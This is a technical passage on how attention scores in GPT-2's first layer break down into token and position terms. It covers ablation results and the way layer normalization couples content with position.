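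Two of the terms depend only on position, apart from normalization. The score for the key position alone rises almost steadily along the sequence, so it is highest for the most recent positions the causal mask leaves visible. The position–position term oscillates but is also highest for nearby positions. Together they make a head favor recent tokens. This does not require orthogonal vectors, because one direction along which the position vectors advance steadily is enough for the first term. This preference is also broader than the rule "attend to the previous position" in the proofs.

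The token–token term then selects among the nearby tokens. In one head, the fragment "iens" gives its highest score to "sap", which helps the model put the word "sapiens" back together. Another head attends mostly to the current token, because its token–token term outweighs the positional ones.

Kamoda and colleagues measured the importance of each term by removing it and recording how much the attention weights changed. In the two heads they examined most closely, the mixed token–position terms mattered less than the others. This agrees with Ke and colleagues' finding that the mixed terms in BERT are uniform, and it supports proofs that leave these terms out. The average covariance between token and position embeddings was also 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding. But an average can't rule out small, systematic overlaps that add up over many tokens, and these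 results cover only the first layer of one small model.

Even exact orthogonality would not fully separate position from content in GPT-2, because before attention the model divides the sum $e_{s_i} + p_i$ by its standard deviation, which depends on both vectors. Rare words tend to have embeddings with a larger variance, so the division shrinks their positional part more. Suppose a common word's embedding has the same variance as the position vector and a rare word's has four times as much. If the vectors are uncorrelated, the positional part is 37% smaller for the rare word.

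GPT-2 seems to use this division. Its first position vector has an exceptionally large variance, and the score for that position is negative before normalization. Dividing by a large number brings the score closer to zero, which raises it above the scores of other positions. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this lets a head attend to the first token when nothing nearby is relevant. Most of the convergence proofs omit this normalization, so they also omit a way for content and position to interact that does not depend on their inner product.
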